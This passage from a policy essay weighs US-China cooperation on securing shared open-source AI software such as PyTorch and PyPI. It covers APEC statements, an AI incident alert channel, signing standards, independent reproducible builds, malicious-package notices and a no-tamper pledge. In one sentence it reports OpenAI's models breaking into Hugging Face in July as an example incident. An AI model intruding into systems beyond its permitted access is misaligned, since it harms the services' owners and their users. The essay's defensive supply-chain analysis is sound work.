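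Such work carries considerable political risk. On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report that compared Chinese open-weight models to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress funded a $5 billion programme to replace. The committees had sought documents from three American companies, including Airbnb and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, about their use of Chinese models. A year earlier Interconnected had named both as users of such models and said that many other companies preferred not to disclose their use. The report is about models rather than PyTorch, but a politician who accepts the comparison could easily extend it to code that Huawei's engineers write.

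In Keohane's terms, a routine patch can pass as harmony, which needs no political decision, so nobody has to defend it in Congress. Once officials regard the same patch as cooperation with China, they may ask which country gains more from it. Keohane warned that governments sometimes reject arrangements that benefit both sides because the other side would benefit more. Calling this work cooperation could be risky in China too, where the industry ministry has already punished Alibaba Cloud over its handling of the Log4j flaw.

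No study seems to have tested how calling this work cooperation between rivals affects support for it. The label would probably do more harm than good for ordinary patches and private reports, because they already happen without it. Engineers can call them maintenance and coordinated disclosure, which is accurate and tells users more. Even China Daily, a state-run newspaper, writes about the two countries "converging" on shared standards. Avoiding the label wouldn't work for anything that requires a government to change its rules, such as letting Chinese companies keep an embargo without breaking the 48-hour reporting rule. Officials would have to approve that openly, and critics would call it cooperation whatever supporters called it.

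## What wider cooperation would involve

American and Chinese officials have both endorsed secure open-source software but have promised very little action. Most of the practical work would fall to package registries, foundations and companies.

### What the governments have agreed

The most direct official statement on open-source AI comes from APEC (Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation), a forum of 21 economies that includes the United States and China. Its digital ministers met in Chengdu on 23 July 2026 and encouraged members to support open-source models and projects with "strong security assurance through development and deployment" (APEC, 2026).

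The ministers' statement commits no one to act, so either government could comply with it while spending nothing on protecting PyTorch. The ministers didn't define strong security assurance, set a deadline or appoint anyone to check compliance. They acknowledged that members have "different approaches" to AI policy, and they made even the exchange of advice on supply chains voluntary. A forum held in Chengdu the next day repeated the sentence on open source without adding detail, according to a second statement from APEC (2026).

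At least one proposal at the meeting was more ambitious. *China Hosts 2026 APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting*, from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, describes a call for members to recognise each other's standards, monitor risks together and give each other early warning. The ministers' text includes none of these measures.

The two governments have also agreed to warn each other about AI incidents. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September, in talks that left out chip export controls. Presidents Trump and Xi adopted the idea at their Washington summit that week. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House had announced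 a communication channel for incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The dialogue was to meet by November. Xinhua confirmed both on the Chinese side in *Urgent* (2026).

China's commerce ministry said that the two countries held the first AI dialogue under their trade talks in September (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). Bucknall and colleagues mention an earlier one in Geneva in May 2024.

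On 10 November, Bessent said that Trump and Xi's next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue and that the two sides would share methods for testing models (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). A week later, the November talks were still due, and neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

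When Trump and Xi met on 19 November, Xi called for closer contact to prevent AI risks, according to Xinhua (*Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь*, 2026). Afterwards, Bessent instead highlighted the leaders' agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The same day as the meeting, Trump also vowed to other APEC leaders that he would oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate AI (Castillo and Kurtenbach, *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics*, 2026). By 5 December, neither government appeared to have announced a separate session of the dialogue. The presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

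Even a working channel might do little for shared software. Bessent wants each side to be able to warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. OpenAI's models breaking into Hugging Face in July would probably have qualified, but the theft of LiteLLM's publishing credentials probably wouldn't have. Governments would also have to warn each other very quickly to help, because PyPI blocked both malicious LiteLLM releases within about two and a half hours. The channel would be more useful for slower problems, such as a weakness in a widely used signing algorithm or a backdoor that one government suspects the other of planting.

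### UN norms and allied guidance

In 2015, a UN group of experts from 20 governments, including those of the United States and China, agreed on 11 broad, voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. Under one norm, states should take reasonable steps to protect the integrity of supply chains and try to prevent the use of "harmful hidden functions". Under another, they should encourage responsible reporting of flaws and share information about remedies. The UN General Assembly called on all members to be guided by the group's report.

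On paper, these norms cover much of what is needed to secure this software. But each government can decide for itself which steps are reasonable, and the norms don't clearly forbid a government from staying silent about a flaw it has found.

In 2018 the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, an independent group of former officials and experts that included Joseph Nye and two Chinese members, proposed a firmer rule. The rule would bar states and other actors from tampering with products and services in development or production if this could substantially impair the stability of cyberspace. It would still let a state tamper with a few individual devices for espionage or police work. A government could argue that a PyTorch backdoor that activates on only a few machines is just as harmless. The rule is therefore weakest against targeted backdoors, which shared dependence also does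 little to prevent.

The United States and its partners have worked on AI supply chains without China. In 2026, for example, agencies from eight countries published joint guidance on the subject. Chinese developers can follow the guidance as easily as anyone else, but the Chinese government had no say in it and has little reason to promote it.

In November, China objected to a separate American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, said countries should not form closed, exclusive circles in AI (曾, 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*). China's complaint about being left out is fair, though its own 48-hour rule is one reason other countries hesitate to share details of flaws with it.

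### Four risks to check

Bucknall and colleagues studied which kinds of AI safety research rivals could share. They consider four risks:

1. The work could make AI more capable in general, including in dangerous ways.
2. It could help the rival more than it helps one's own side.
3. It could expose secrets.
4. It could give the partner an opening to do harm.

The paper concludes that shared protocols and research on ways to verify agreements may be especially suitable for cooperation between rivals. Its example of the fourth risk is a partner who hides a backdoor in jointly developed infrastructure. Because a protocol is a written procedure, each side can read all of it and write its own software to carry it out. With shared infrastructure, which is working software or equipment, each side would have to inspect everything its partner contributed, including every update.

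Protocols aren't automatically safe, however. Dual EC, which the NSA reportedly weakened, was a published standard that anyone could read.

PyTorch belongs to the riskier group because it is shared infrastructure, but developers in both countries already use it. A new step therefore needs to make the existing arrangement safer, which is easier than justifying a new joint project. The table rates five possible steps on the four risks. The ratings are rough judgments, and Bucknall and colleagues did not assess these steps.

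| Step | More capable AI | Help to the rival | Exposed secrets | Opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common signing and provenance standards | Very low | Very low | Low | Low, unless the standard hides a weakness |
| Independent builds in both countries | Very low | Very low | Low | Low |
| Joint funding of maintainers | Low | Low | Low | Moderate, because donors may gain influence |
| Fast notice of compromised packages | Very low | Very low | Very low | Moderate, because someone could send false notices |
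| Pledge not to tamper | None | None | Low | Moderate, because one side may relax while the other cheats |

The first two risks are small for all of these steps because none of them makes a model more capable. American officials might still object to any measure that makes software more reliable for Chinese laboratories. But those laboratories can already use the software, and American laboratories would get the same protection.

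### Common standards for signing and provenance

Most of the standards for this step already exist. OpenSSF hosts Sigstore, a set of free signing tools, and SLSA, a specification for recording how someone built a file. Neither has a nationality requirement. The main task is to get services in both countries to accept each other's records.

PyPI could start by adding Gitee to the services that support trusted publishing, though no public proposal to do so seems to exist. PyPI would have to trust Gitee to identify the pipeline behind each release. If Gitee misidentified a pipeline, by mistake or under government pressure, an attacker could publish malicious versions of projects that had chosen Gitee. The attacker couldn't publish releases of a project that had registered only its GitHub pipeline. Likewise, someone who compromised GitHub couldn't publish releases of Chinese projects that had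 registered only their Gitee pipelines.

Projects would have to reveal which repository and pipeline produced each release, and when. Most of this is already public for open-source projects, though a company that builds its releases on private machines might need to remove internal names. Public logs would help expose cheating, because a maintainer who found a signed release that nobody on the project had made would know that someone had misused the pipeline or the signing service.

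Choosing the signature algorithm could be the hardest part. China has a national signature algorithm, SM2, and in 2025 it began seeking proposals for its own quantum-resistant algorithms. After Dual EC, Chinese officials have reason to distrust an algorithm that Americans chose, and American officials could be just as suspicious of a Chinese one. A release could carry two signatures, one from each country's algorithm, and installers could require both. A forger would then have to break both algorithms, so neither country would have to rely on the other's algorithm.

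### Independent builds in both countries

A team in the United States and another in China could each build every PyTorch release from the public source and compare the hashes. If both hashes matched the official file's, neither the official pipeline nor either team would have secretly added anything.

Tsinghua University, which already runs a PyPI mirror, could host the Chinese team, and an American university could host the other. PyTorch's maintainers would supply exact build instructions. The rivalry between the two countries would be an advantage, because each government might be able to pressure the team in its own country but not the team in the other.

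The teams would need a way to stop either from copying the other's result. Each could first publish a hash of its result combined with a long random number, then reveal the result and the number once both hashes were public. A team that hadn't done the work would be unable to reveal a correct result that matched its hash.

This step would require the two teams to share few secrets, because the source code is public. But it would not cover Nvidia's closed libraries or detect a backdoor in the source code itself. PyTorch's maintainers would first have to make its builds reproducible. Until then, the teams would spend most of their time investigating false alarms.

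The comparison should happen before a release goes out. The table below extends the earlier example of a targeted backdoor, in which investigators could blame the state for one in four discovered backdoors, and the state lost 100 each time it was blamed. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the two teams catch 80% of backdoors added during the build and other people would catch 20% of those the teams miss. The total chance of discovery is then 80% + (20% × 20%) = 84%.

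| Invented case | Gain | Harm at home | Expected loss from blame | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No comparison | 70 | 5 | 20% × 25% × 100 = 5 | 60 |
| Comparison long after release | 70 | 5 | 84% × 25% × 100 = 21 | 44 |
| Comparison before release | 20% × 70 = 14 | 20% × 5 = 1 | 84% × 25% × 100 = 21 | −8 |

If the comparison happens late, the attack is still worthwhile for the state, which has already got what it wanted and will probably escape blame. Comparing early stops four out of five attempts before anyone installs the file, so it works even if nobody learns who was responsible. It also delays each release, and maintainers would probably want to waive that delay for urgent security fixes. Attackers could then try to hide their code in an urgent fix.

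The Reproducible Builds project, a group of open-source developers, has long encouraged independent parties to rebuild the same software. In 2025, Google launched a service that rebuilds popular packages from PyPI and other registries. Nobody appears to have proposed that an American group and a Chinese group rebuild the same packages, so that part is also only a suggestion.

### Joint funding of maintainers

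Companies in both countries could pay into one fund for the security of packages they all use. Either Alpha-Omega or the PyTorch Foundation could run it. The PyTorch Foundation already collects fees from Huawei and Alibaba Cloud. Huawei's OpenSSF membership in 2025 was a partial precedent. No one seems to have publicly proposed a dedicated American and Chinese fund.

The earlier example of 20 packages shows why a shared fund would be useful and why the companies would likely disagree over how to divide its cost. Protecting all 20 costs $1 million a year and is worth $600,000 to the American company and $500,000 to the Chinese one. Neither will pay more than its own benefit, so the Chinese company must pay between $400,000 and $500,000, and the American company the rest. If they split the cost equally, the American company gets the whole $100,000 surplus. If they pay in proportion to their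 benefits, the American company pays about $545,000 and gains $55,000, while the Chinese company pays about $455,000 and gains $45,000.

Each company would have an incentive to understate how much it needs the packages, to pay less. Fixed fees based on company size would remove that incentive, though some companies would pay more than the work was worth to them. The fund could also collect pledges only if they total at least $1 million. This would protect companies from paying their share and then finding that their rivals hadn't.

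The donors wouldn't have to reveal which packages their own systems depend on, a list that would help an attacker. The fund could choose packages using public data on how many other projects use them. Published accounts would show if a donor stopped paying, and maintainers could report what they had done with the money.

Improper influence would be much harder to notice. A maintainer who depends on one company's money might approve its changes too readily, or give it early warning of a flaw. Paying maintainers through a foundation that doesn't let donors choose the recipients would reduce this danger, though a company could still offer a maintainer a job. The fund should also pay only for security work. Otherwise American critics could fairly say it was improving the performance of Chinese chips, and Chinese critics could say the same about Nvidia's.

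### Fast notice of compromised packages

Sharing warnings about malicious packages may be the easiest step, because a warning only identifies the file to avoid. Unlike a report of a flaw, it doesn't need to stay secret, so it could go to everyone at the same time. China's 48-hour rule would hardly matter, because a government that received the warning early would learn almost nothing it could use.

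PyPI could publish a signed list of the files it has blocked, with their hashes, so that mirrors could remove them too. Hugging Face and ModelScope could publish similar lists for models. A mirror that checked PyPI's list every five minutes would offer a bad release for only about five minutes longer than PyPI did. Hashes would also have helped identify the malicious model that stayed on Ollama after Hugging Face removed it, because the two copies were identical. They wouldn't catch a copy that an attacker had changed by even one byte.

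An attacker who could send false notices might make thousands of companies block a clean version of PyTorch, or a security fix for it. Each operator should therefore check each notice's signature and make sure it can quickly undo any block. For very popular packages, operators could also require a second registry or security company to confirm the warning, though this would leave users exposed for a few more minutes.

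Outsiders could easily repeat the search of Chinese mirrors described in *IntelliRadar* to test whether the mirrors' operators were doing what they had agreed to do. If PyPI numbered its notices in order, operators could also tell when they had missed one.

*IntelliRadar* identified the lack of formal notices to mirrors, and OpenSSF already maintains a public database of malicious packages that any operator may download. The call for joint early warning at the APEC meeting comes closest to official support for this step, although it concerned AI in general. No government needs to approve this step, and a few engineers at PyPI and the mirrors could probably build most of it within weeks. It would protect users even if only some operators joined.

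### A pledge not to tamper

The last step, which only governments could make work, would be for the United States and China each to promise not to plant flaws in named projects such as PyTorch, vLLM and PyPI, or help anyone else do so. The Global Commission proposed the general principle, but no one appears to have publicly backed a pledge between these two countries on named AI software, so this step is also a suggestion.

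Naming the protected projects makes the pledge clearer but creates a loophole. A state could keep its pledge about Hugging Face's Transformers while tampering with one of the library's many dependencies. The pledge would have to cover everything the named projects install. Even then, it might suggest that tampering with any other software was acceptable.

Neither government would probably agree to report every flaw it found, because both use such flaws for spying. They would give up less by promising only not to create new ones. But a government that broke this promise could claim the flaw was an accident, since a deliberate flaw can look exactly like a programmer's mistake.

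The pledge would require the governments to reveal almost nothing beyond the list, but neither could then check whether the other was complying. Researchers might find a backdoor without being able to prove who planted it. After more than two years, nobody has proved who was behind Jia Tan. The September incident channel would let either government ask the other about a suspicious change. A guilty government could deny responsibility, but an innocent one could help by sharing records or arresting criminals on its territory.

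The 2015 agreement between Xi and President Obama is a mixed precedent. Each promised that his government would not hack to steal trade secrets for its companies. The security company FireEye saw far fewer break-ins by Chinese groups afterwards, but it dated the start of the decline to 2014, so it is unclear how much the pledge contributed. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking its promise. A pledge not to plant flaws in shared software would be harder to enforce, because a planted flaw may never be found, whereas a company can often tell that someone has stolen its files.

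A promise that nobody can check may still be useful if it gives cautious officials an argument against a risky operation. The presidents have been willing to make such promises. The November agreement on military AI resembles one from 2024, when the two countries agreed to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and neither agreement has a published way to verify compliance. But defenders shouldn't relax any safeguard in return for the pledge. Independent builds would make a violation more likely to be discovered.

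### Nuclear locks as a precedent

In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union designs for permissive action links, which are coded locks for nuclear weapons. Both countries wanted to avoid accidents, but Bucknall and colleagues add that sharing was possible because early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about weapons.

The shared interest is even stronger with software. Americans benefited indirectly from locks on Soviet nuclear weapons, through a lower risk of war, whereas a fix to PyTorch protects computers in both countries. Signing standards and lists of malicious packages are also safe to share because they reveal almost nothing about a country's AI, though details of unpublished flaws are more sensitive.

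The United States was less willing to share the lock technology with China. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the Clinton administration had decided against it in the early 1990s, fearing that it would teach the Chinese too much about American weapons. Officials evidently would not share even a safeguard agreed to be good for everyone once they thought that doing so would expose secrets. Open-source software largely avoids this problem because the code is already public.

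The Soviet Union also didn't have to install anything American. Its engineers could take the basic idea and build their own locks, so the episode was closer to sharing a protocol than to sharing infrastructure. By contrast, a Chinese laboratory that updates PyTorch runs code that Americans wrote, and has to trust the next update as well. The nuclear case is therefore a better argument for common standards than for jointly maintained software.

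The two cases also differ in what the helper gives up. A lock on a Soviet warhead deprived the United States of nothing, since no American plan depended on an unauthorised Soviet launch. Making PyTorch more secure would close a route that American and Chinese spies might both want to use. Some officials in each country would therefore have a reason to oppose the work, even if it greatly benefited their own laboratories.

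The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 is a better model for the independent builds. American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other country's test site, to try out ways of checking limits on the size of tests. Bucknall and colleagues credit such work with helping arms control agreements to progress. Each side could check the result for itself, as two teams can when they build the same release. The scientists needed permission to enter a rival's secret sites, but engineers in Beijing and California could compare PyTorch builds from their own offices.
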